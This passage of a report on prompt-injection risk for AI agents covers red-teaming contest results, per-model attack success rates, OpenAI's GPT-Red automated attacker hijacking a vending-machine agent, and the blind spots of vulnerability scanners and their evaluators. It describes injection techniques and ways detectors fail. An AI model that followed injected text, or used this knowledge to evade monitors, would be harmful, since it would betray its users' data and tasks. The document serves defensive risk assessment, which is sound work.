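Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. A single attempt from this collection produced a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attempts per scenario produced violations in nearly all scenarios for most models.

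Human contestants may not be the strongest attackers either. OpenAI rebuilt some of the second contest's scenarios and attacked GPT-5.1 with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find injections, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13 per cent.

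Real attackers can also have some of the contestants' advantages. An attacker can buy the same commercial assistant his victim uses and rehearse on it. If the target is an open-source project, he can copy the whole setup, as Khan did with Cline's. But rehearsing against the library's assistant would be much harder if the library had built it privately and kept its instructions and tools secret.

The published rates are therefore best read as the success rate of an average attempt by someone with unusually good information. They can be far too low for an attacker who rehearses or has several chances, and are probably too high for a stranger who writes one email without knowing anything about the agent.

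### Uneven effort

Contestants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, so a low attack success rate could reflect a lack of interest. Gray Swan reduced this problem by hiding the models' names and showing each contestant a different random list. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers. The models' ranking also stayed much the same throughout the contest. Comparisons with GPT-5.1 are weaker because it was added in the second of the two main rounds.

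The top 50 people made about 88 per cent of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. The averages therefore mostly describe a few dozen persistent contestants, rather than beginners who gave up quickly. They still combine people of very different ability, because persistent contestants aren't necessarily skilled.

Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the second contest, even against the strongest models and after thousands of attempts per model. If the models had had only a few weaknesses, successes would probably have become rarer as contestants exhausted them. But contestants kept reusing methods that worked, so the steady success rate doesn't mean that they kept discovering new weaknesses.

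### Organisers, sponsors and governments

Gray Swan sells protection against the attacks its contests collect. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company uses the data to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, software that blocks harmful model inputs and outputs. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Zico Kolter, one of its founders and a senior author of both papers, is also on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

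AI developers helped pay for both contests. Anthropic proposed the second, Meta helped design its scenarios, and employees of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI helped write the paper. After the first contest, Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models anonymous at the developers' request.

Gray Swan benefits if models look vulnerable, while each developer would like its own models to look safer than its competitors'. Anthropic, whose models did best in both contests, sponsored both, but so did developers whose models did worse. Hiding the models' names made it difficult for contestants to favour any developer. The choice of scenarios and the decision to turn off filters could still affect the results, and an outsider can't easily tell how.

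Government institutes provided some scrutiny. The UK's AISI was the main sponsor of the first contest and reviewed appeals, and its US counterpart co-judged it. In the second contest, both commented on the scoring and the paper. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also contributed to the analysis methods, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Both institutes receive the full data, but their scrutiny isn't an independent audit because their employees are co-authors.

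Other researchers can download the test environment from the second contest and try their own attacks. Gray Swan has released only 95 of the contestants' attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and on none of the commercial models. This limits how much the release helps real attackers, but it also means outsiders can't repeat most of the transfer experiment.

### IPI Black

In October 2026, Gray Swan launched IPI Black, a larger indirect injection contest. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and that new scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November.

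A month after that date, the front page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed no results for IPI Black. It did show results from Hazard Hunt, another contest, which tested 24 models from 16 to 27 November. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so the gap between the strongest and weakest models was still wide. The page doesn't show how many of these attacks were indirect injections, so the figures can't be used in place of IPI Black results.

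When its results appear, they will be hard to compare with those of the earlier contests. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. A lower success rate could mean that the models have improved or that the contest attracted fewer strong attackers, although $300,000 may have brought some of them back.

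## Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed

The contest results are success rates for single attempts, but for its threat model the library needs the chance that someone will hijack its assistant over a longer period, such as a year. An attacker who fails with one email can send another, and several attackers may try, so a small success rate per attempt can add up to a considerable risk.

### Repeated attempts

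Suppose every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

```
k-attempt success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 50 independent attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

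Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provide a check on the formula. Gray Swan tested the model with a benchmark built from attacks in its first contest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Gray Swan picked attacks that had worked on several models and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7, 33.6 and 63 per cent. With p at 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99 per cent after a hundred, which is far too high.

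### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

The formula assumes a single p, but 4.7 per cent is an average over scenarios, and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If a benchmark had only two scenarios, and an attempt succeeded 9 per cent of the time in one and 0.4 per cent in the other, the average would also be 4.7 per cent.

| Attempts | Easy scenario | Hard scenario | Average of the two | Formula applied to 4.7% | Reported for Opus 4.5 |
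|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 61% | 4% | 32.5% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 33% | 66.5% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is right for each scenario separately. By the hundredth attempt, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the easy scenario, so more attempts there can barely raise the average, and the chance of success in the hard scenario rises slowly. Applying the formula to the average treats both scenarios as moderately easy, which gives too high an answer whenever scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker has more than one attempt. This invented pair comes close to the reported results, but so would many other mixtures, so we can't infer from it how difficulty varied in the real benchmark.

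Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a more extreme case. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen, and 0.54 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The formula would predict at least one success in 66 per cent of the scenarios, but all the successes came in one of the 14 (7 per cent).

The library has one assistant and doesn't know whether it resembles the easy scenario or the hard one. If the library thinks the two are equally likely, 66.5 per cent is a sensible estimate of the risk from 100 attempts. But the library would learn more by testing its own assistant, since the true figure is either about 100 per cent or about 33 per cent.

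The formula can also underestimate the chance of success because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Someone who can read the agent's replies may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models with single messages and with conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with a single message and 24.7 per cent with a conversation, but for three Amazon models, conversations worked less often. Cisco attacked the models directly, so its figures don't apply to an attack sent in a stranger's email, where the sender may never see the assistant's replies.

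When a developer publishes a success rate for several attempts, that rate is better to use than one calculated from the single-attempt rate.

### Results for current models

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gives results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic had stopped reporting the older one because its models had scored at or near the best possible for several releases. The new benchmark has 28 indirect injection scenarios, with harmful goals such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments. Contestants supplied the attacks, and the testers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 that worked well across models.

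The card gives rates for both one attempt and 15 attempts for three models, so the formula can be tried again:

| Model | One attempt | Formula for 15 attempts | Measured within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates all three, although rounding may explain much of the difference for Opus 5. An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. The most resistant model from outside Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. The rates for the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were 30.4 and 43.9 per cent.

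Anthropic published these comparisons and its own models did best, but the published test conditions don't obviously favour them. Anthropic switched off its extra safeguards, while the other developers' models ran on their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because contestants had developed the attacks partly on that model.

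In December 2026, Gray Swan published newer results on its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were almost as resistant. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, was the most vulnerable at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

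Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent may not be comparable, even though both figures allow 15 attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains the tracker's measure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, but none of these news reports identifies the tracker's scenarios or says that its attacks are the 1,130 from the system card. The difference of 0.3 percentage points could easily come from the choice of scenarios. The gap between 2.3 and 94.3 per cent is much more informative because both figures come from the tracker.

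Gray Swan's numbers also show how much the success rate depends on the choice of attacks. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 94.3 per cent within 15 attacks requires an average of at least 17 per cent per attack. In Hazard Hunt, Gray Swan's November contest, only 11.4 per cent of attempts on the same Nvidia model succeeded. The tracker probably uses attacks that had already proved effective, as the system card's benchmark does.

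TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests of its own models, indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77 per cent against Sol, 3.32 against Terra and 2.94 against Luna. Luna was therefore the most resistant of the three in these tests, but the least resistant in the benchmark that Anthropic reported.

Some developers report robustness in ways that can't be compared. VentureBeat examined four developers' disclosures in spring 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on its connections to outside services. Google said Gemini 3 had become more resistant but gave no number. Meta published results for protective software that runs alongside a model, rather than for the model itself. To compare suppliers fairly, a buyer needs the same attacks run against each one.

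### Differences between surfaces

A model can resist injections well in one kind of work and badly in another. The table gives results for four Anthropic models in reasoning mode, without extra safeguards. The first column of results is for 15 attempts, and the others are for single attempts.

| Model | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
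| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Opus 4.8 was much weaker in a browser than its benchmark result suggested. A single attempt succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on the benchmark, but 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded in the browser, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 test environments. Mythos 5 came second of the four models on the benchmark but did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser. Sonnet 5 did worst on the benchmark but best in the browser.

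These tests used different attackers, which explains part of the variation. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, while professional human attackers supplied the browser attacks. Anthropic also selected browser environments in which the model was certain to see the attack. But Sonnet 5 did well in the browser test, so that test wasn't simply harder, and the models seem to have different weaknesses.

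Reasoning mode didn't have a consistent effect either. With it on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent in coding but rose from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in the browser.

Comparisons over time can mislead too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of 8.0 per cent for browser attacks against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Anthropic then replaced the test with a different set of environments and attacks, so the later figure of 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 does not show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable.

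The browser attack success rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5 per cent with the safeguards of May 2026 and 0.08 per cent, or one success in 1,290 attempts, with the strongest safeguards available in July. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5 per cent applies to Anthropic's own browser products. Developers who build on the model through its programming interface don't get those safeguards automatically. If the library built a browsing assistant that way, the rate without safeguards would be the better starting point.

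### Automated attackers

A low success rate may also reflect the limits of the people who attacked the model. One sign of this is that OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios. That figure depends on how many attempts GPT-Red had, so a threat model shouldn't use it as the success rate of one email.

According to Help Net Security, GPT-Red improves through self-play. It sends an injection to a defending model, reads the response and revises its attack. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, while the defending models earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new methods. OpenAI gave this training as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, and few attackers could afford to train a comparable model.

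GPT-Red also succeeded outside simulations. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulated version before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of one item to 50 cents, getting an expensive new item listed at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red's practice carried over to the real machine, but one live test isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

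OpenAI now uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models. One of these attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-Red attacked Sol directly, rather than through a tool, only 0.05 per cent of attempts succeeded. The improvement is real, but Sol had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. TechRepublic notes that independent testers still need to establish whether the improvement holds elsewhere.

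Anthropic's coding tests show what an automated attacker can gain by persisting. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios, or about a third. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, partly because each extra attempt makes a real attacker easier to notice.

### Many copies of one attack

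Automated attackers produce thousands of successful attacks, and a developer may cite the total as evidence of thorough testing. *PIPETTE* (2026) examines the assumption that an attacker with a higher success rate finds more of a model's weaknesses, and that training on its attacks therefore makes the model more robust.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies on 40 tasks with three attacks that neither had seen before.

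| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which the tool succeeded (of 560) | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the worst of the three new attacks (of 40) | 19 | 11 |

The model that trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. The researchers think this is partly because an attack tool that finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, keeps using it. Both tools are supposed to vary their attacks, but they measure variety by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

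With only 40 tasks, chance could explain some of the gap between 19 and 11. The researchers also chose tasks where simple attacks worked on the original model, so neither number is a typical success rate. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

They built a tool, also called PIPETTE, that sorts attacks by technique and earns an extra reward for finding a new technique. They used its attacks to train a model to check that each action served the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average in AgentDojo's tasks, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

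Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's claim to have tested thousands of attacks unless they know how many techniques those attacks used. If an agent resists 7,000 attacks that are rewordings of seven, its developer has mostly learned how it handles those seven. The k-attempt calculation can also be wrong for this reason. Someone who sends 100 versions of a failed trick has a much smaller chance of success than the formula gives. An attacker with a new technique may succeed far more often than the developer would predict from the test.

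### Exposure and expected harm

The library also needs to estimate how often attackers will try and how much a success would cost. A simple calculation combines these with the success rate:

```
expected harm per year = attempts reaching the agent × success rate per attempt × harm per success
```

Suppose the library's assistant reads 20,000 outside emails a year. The threat is that one of them makes the assistant send the list of overdue loans to a stranger. Since the inputs to the estimate are uncertain, the library works out a low, a middle and a high case.

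| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails reaching the context window each year | 2 | 20 | 200 | A guess |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3.1% | Benchmark results for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cost of one success | $5,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | A guess, covering staff time, legal advice and letters to readers |
| Expected cost per year | $20 | $2,000 | $620,000 | The product of the three inputs |

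The number of hostile emails is the weakest input to the estimate. In the nearest measurement, Khodayari and colleagues found injections in about 8 web pages per million. At that rate, 20,000 emails a year would include about one injection every six years. But their count is a minimum, and an injection left on a web page for any agent that visits is different from an email aimed at the library. The library could improve its guess by searching its old mail for injections.

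The success rates come from measurements, but applying them to the library is another guess. The library's attackers may be weaker or stronger than the contestants, and its mail may be easier or harder to attack than the benchmark's scenarios.

The high case costs 31,000 times as much as the low one, so the library can't use the calculation to set a budget, but it can use it to compare changes. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5 would cut the expected cost by a factor of about 15 in any of the cases, as long as the ratio between their benchmark results held for the library's mail. If the assistant could open only one reader's record at a time, each successful attack would expose one reader instead of everyone on the list. The library can estimate how much each change would help without knowing how many hostile emails it receives.

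An annual average can also obscure the size of a single loss. In the middle case, the average is $2,000 a year, but with 0.1 expected successes a year, the library should expect to lose $20,000 about once a decade. If the assistant could also expose every reader's full borrowing history, the library should calculate that harm separately, because it might not be able to recover from such a loss even if the annual average is small.

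Casual and determined attackers need separate estimates too. The middle case covers 20 unrelated emails. For one person who targets the library with 15 different injections, the better figure is Opus 4.8's attack success rate within 15 attempts, which is 5.5 per cent. If the library guesses that such a person has a one in ten chance of appearing in a given year, its estimate of the annual risk of a successful attack rises by about half a percentage point.

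If a company's assistant has many users, a single hostile web page can lead to many attempted attacks. If 100,000 copies of the assistant read the page and the success rate is 0.2 per cent, the expected number of hijacked agents is 200. But the copies use the same model and read the same text, often for similar tasks, so the attacks are likely to succeed or fail together. The page might hijack none of the copies or tens of thousands.

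## What vulnerability scanning finds and misses

The library could improve its estimate by testing its own assistant. Most organisations look for weaknesses with a vulnerability scanner, a tool that searches code, dependencies or a running system for known or recognisable faults. A clean scan is useful evidence about the library's ordinary software, but it provides very little evidence about what a stranger's email could make the assistant do.

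### How scanners examine ordinary software

A dependency scanner lists the third-party packages a program uses, with their version numbers, and looks each one up in a database of published vulnerabilities. If the library's website uses version 2.3 of a package and the database lists a flaw that version 2.4 fixed, the scanner recommends the upgrade. It doesn't examine what the package does, so it can't find a flaw that nobody has reported.

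Static analysis reads a program without running it. It would probably find the faulty log-in page, because the code puts a visitor's name straight into the text of an SQL command.

Dynamic testing attacks the running program and checks how it responds. For example, a testing tool might submit a quotation mark in a login form and look for a database error. Dynamic testing doesn't need the source code, but it can find only the faults that its inputs trigger.

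All three methods work best on faults that have a location, match a recognisable pattern, produce the same result every time, and disappear after a code patch. Prompt injection fits none of these conditions well.

If a stranger's email makes the library's AI assistant send him the list of overdue loans, each program has still worked as intended, so a scanner has no faulty line of code to report. It could report the place where outside text enters, but every useful agent has one. *SkillSecurer* (2026) notes that a scanner from the security company Snyk warns about third-party content even when reading that content is the skill's whole purpose.

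An attack on the log-in page has to use characters that mean something in SQL, so a tester can list them. But an instruction in English can take countless forms, and harmless text often contains the same words. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) reports keyword rules that mistook unrelated uses of "ignore" for prompt injection. The email with the false delivery address contains no instruction for a rule to match.

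A model's output is partly random, so an email that hijacks the assistant once may fail the next time. Many successful contest attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a developer who can't reproduce a reported attack may wrongly dismiss it.

Patching the log-in page with a parameterised query removes the fault. Retraining a model only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and the library can't retrain a model it rents from a provider. It can usually change only what surrounds the model, such as the assistant's permissions.

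Ordinary software doesn't always fit the four assumptions either. Some faults appear only when two events happen in a particular order, and a missing permission check has no suspicious pattern for a scanner to match. Hofer, Fischer and Baader draw a sharper contrast in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, a page from Snyk. They say a code vulnerability either exists or doesn't, so finding every one or proving that none exists is a viable strategy, whereas nobody can generally prove that a model will never make a dangerous tool call. This slightly overstates what conventional scanning can do, since it rarely proves that a large program is free of faults. But the repaired log-in page is safe from SQL injection whatever name a visitor types, and developers have no comparable repair for a model.

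### Taint tracking with a model in the path

Taint tracking is a form of analysis that follows untrusted input to a dangerous operation. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers have studied it since the 1970s. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for agent code that does it in four steps:

1. It marks the sources of untrusted values, such as web requests, function inputs and a model's output.
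2. It builds a graph of how values move through the code.
3. It looks for steps that make a value safe, such as a parameterised query.
4. It checks whether an untrusted, or tainted, value can reach a dangerous operation, called a sink. Running a command is one example.

This works on the log-in page because the code determines where the visitor's name goes. It is much harder for the library's assistant. The lecturer's email asking about a book for her course is tainted because it came from outside. The model read the email, searched the catalogue for the title and wrote a reply. An analyst has to decide whether the model's output is tainted too.

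If the analysis treats the model's output as clean, it loses track of the email. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that two established analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, do this because they never mark a model's output as a taint source. If the analysis treats the output as tainted, it flags the catalogue search, the reply and everything else the assistant does after reading the email. Those warnings are technically correct, because the title it searched for did come from the lecturer, but the assistant can't answer her without letting an outsider's words affect its tool calls.

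Xu and colleagues measured how many false alarms result from flagging everything. In 62 Python files that use language models, they paired each prompt input with every dangerous operation in the same file, giving 353 pairs. Three reviewers judged that an attacker's text could get from the input to the operation in 110 of them. Flagging every pair found all 110 but raised 243 false alarms, so only 31.2 per cent of the alarms were correct. This is a crude baseline because it doesn't check whether the code connects the model's output to the operation.

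The paper's own method, PRISM, first labels whether the model's output copies each input, summarises it, reduces it to a yes or no, or ignores it. PRISM then drops inputs that leave no trace in the output and uses another model to examine the code for the rest. In its best result, it found 93.6 per cent of the real paths, and 72.5 per cent of its alarms were correct. However, only 7 per cent of inputs in the paper's wider sample left no trace, so most still need the second step.

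An attacker's text can also affect a tool call without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three difficulties this creates for taint tracking. The model may paraphrase the text, so no matching words survive. The text may change which tool the agent calls without supplying any of the call's content. Or the agent may save the text to memory and use it days later, after the record of the first session has ended.

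NeuroTaint, a tool from Cai and colleagues, examines an agent's logs after a run. When it can't find an attacker's content in a tool call, it assesses whether the agent would still have made the call if the outside text had been neutral. On 400 scenarios the researchers built themselves, it found 93.5 per cent of the flows from outside text to sensitive tools, and 92.1 per cent of its alarms were correct.

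But a flow isn't necessarily an attack. The assistant wouldn't have searched for the lecturer's book either if her email had been replaced with neutral text. Cai and colleagues leave the user to decide whether a flow is harmful. For the library, NeuroTaint would be more useful for tracing a theft to the email that caused it than for preventing one.

### CVE records and severity scores

Dependency scanners rely heavily on records from the CVE Program, which gives each published vulnerability a number. A record typically names the product, the affected versions and the type of weakness. The types come from a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists prompt injection as CWE-1427.

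Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, publishes a copy of *CWE 1427*, which classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection. According to the entry, a model often cannot tell which language in a prompt is malicious. The guidance in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* adds that an indirect injection may result from a different weakness, such as trusting a third-party source. Similar attacks can therefore be listed under different weakness types, and a count of CWE 1427 alone will miss some of them.

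A model's general tendency to follow injected text doesn't normally count as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) stated that the ability to inject a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability", and it rates the severity of an injection by its effect on security. The CVE Board's AI working group told the board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This makes sense for a record-keeping system, since an application has a version that its users can replace.

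Three records show what the system captures:

- CVE-2024-3303 concerns GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, from another public vulnerability database, says that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. The record lists the affected versions, so a scanner can find them, but its summary doesn't explain what GitLab changed.
- CVE-2026-78379 concerns a set of tools for agents from Amazon. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could pass a setting through one tool to another and skip the step where a person approves code before it runs. Users had to upgrade the tools to version 0.8.5. The fault was in a permission check, and the remedy didn't require a different model.
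- CVE-2026-22175 concerns OpenClaw. Xu and colleagues describe a message that could get past its list of permitted commands and expose the machine's password file. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in its code too.

A fix can also block the route by which data would leave, as Microsoft's did for EchoLeak. Microsoft made that change on its own servers, so a scanner on a customer's computers had no outdated version to find.

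Xu and colleagues reviewed all the closed reports of prompt injection in OpenClaw's repository and tried to reproduce each one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked, and the researchers credit the models' safety training for stopping the rest. Because that protection comes from the model rather than from OpenClaw, someone who runs an old version of OpenClaw with a weaker model may be vulnerable again. A record that lists only OpenClaw's versions would not show the difference.

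Many records also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVE-2026-22175 scored 7.1, and another of the six OpenClaw flaws, CVE-2026-27001, scored 8.6. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which owns the system, says the base score measures severity, not risk. The base score doesn't include the share of injections that succeed, so replacing a vulnerable model with a resistant one could reduce the library's risk considerably without changing the score.

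A record may also describe only one step in a longer attack. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that records should better show how attackers combine vulnerabilities. Such records would help with cases like Cline's, where the injection became dangerous because of a shared cache and a credential with too many permissions.

### Scanners that attack models

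Other scanners test the model's behaviour by sending it attacks. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) found the same basic design in four of them. An attacker component sends prompts to the target model, and an evaluator uses the replies to decide whether each attack succeeded. The attacks may come from a fixed list, or another model may write them during the test. The evaluator may search the reply for certain words or ask a model to judge it.

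Three widely used scanners differ mainly in how they do this:

- garak, which Nvidia supports, has the largest collection of ready-made attacks of the four that Brokman and colleagues compared. *garak* (2024) divides the scanner into generators, which connect to the target model, probes, which supply the attacks, detectors, which judge the replies, and buffs, which can alter the attacks.
- PyRIT, from Microsoft, can use one model to hold a whole conversation with the target. A second model judges each reply and decides whether to continue.
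- promptfoo lets developers describe tests in a configuration file. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), it generates attacks with plugins and grades the replies automatically.

A scan's results depend on which evaluator judges the replies. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran garak against three models, then had both garak's usual evaluators and a language model judge the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. In one example, a keyword rule counted a refusal as a successful attack.

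Erez and colleagues used a third model as a reference and estimated that garak's usual evaluators were right 72 per cent of the time. Choosing a better evaluator for the unreliable categories raised accuracy to 89 per cent. They checked the reference against human judgements, but it was still a model. The same Fujitsu group had already found error rates of up to 37 per cent in the 2024 version of garak.

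*What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) reports a similar problem outside garak. Eight evaluators judged the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack, and the success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent depending on the evaluator. One widely used evaluator missed 21 of the 48 replies that people had labelled as successes. A library that compared two models with different scanners could easily mistake a difference between evaluators for a difference in safety.

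Judging is easier when the attack has a concrete goal. Snyk's test, which Hofer and colleagues describe, runs an agent in a simulated workplace and checks whether it made the forbidden tool call or sent the secret to the attacker's server. It works like this:

1. The testers put a placeholder where a stranger could write, such as the body of an email, and give the agent a harmless task.
2. When the agent reads the placeholder, an attacking model replaces it with an injection.
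3. A judging model scores the agent's response and explains the score to the attacking model.
4. The software returns the agent to the point before it read the injection, and the attacking model tries a revised version.
5. The loop ends when an injection works or the attacking model has used up its computing budget. The agent then completes the task with the best injection so far, and a program checks the outcome if possible.

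This test is closer to the library's problem than a fixed list of prompts sent to a chatbot. Fixed lists also become less informative as developers train against them, and CAISI calls models' growing resistance to known attacks a key challenge for benchmarks. But Snyk's results depend on its attacking model too. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker or a larger budget could raise the success rates. They compare this to cryptography, where "more secure" roughly means that the best known attack takes more computation.

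A scanner that tests a model by itself may miss the most important parts of the library's assistant. It doesn't check whether the assistant can open one reader's record or all of them, or whether it can send mail. The library would need to test the whole assistant with realistic permissions and fake data.

### Scanners for MCP servers and skills

Some scanners instead inspect the tools and skills that people add to an agent. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes two that check MCP servers. mcp-scan examines an agent's configuration and its tools' descriptions before the agent runs. Cisco's MCP Scanner combines pattern rules with a language model's judgement.

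These scanners have often done badly in tests. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tried mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers, and it detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The scanner also had to start each server to scan it, so hostile code in the start-up routine would have run before the scan finished.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner with only its pattern rules. The scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of cases with a tampered server and 16.3 per cent of cases without one, which is about as good as flagging cases at random. It missed reworded injections and changes to a tool's code that left the tool's description the same. Adding the language model might have improved this result.

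The same test included a tool that monitored the running agent's actions on the computer. The tool flagged every session, harmful or not, because the agent's normal behaviour triggered the tool's standard rules, which were written for servers.

Scanners do better on skills, which come with more text and code to inspect. Yang and colleagues tested four scanners that public skill collections use and two that volunteers provide. The best overall was skill-vetter, from a volunteer, which missed 7.0 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The best of the four that the collections use, Cisco's skill-scanner, missed 4.9 per cent of the malicious skills but flagged 17.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

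When malicious skills are rare, even a scanner with a low false alarm rate can flag many more harmless skills than malicious ones. An earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If Cisco's scanner had the same error rates on that collection, it would catch about 149 of the malicious skills and flag about 17,500 harmless ones, or 117 false alarms for each malicious skill caught. The true ratio may be lower, because the study could have missed malicious skills and the harmless skills in the test may have been unusually difficult. But a reviewer who sees so many false alarms may start approving everything.

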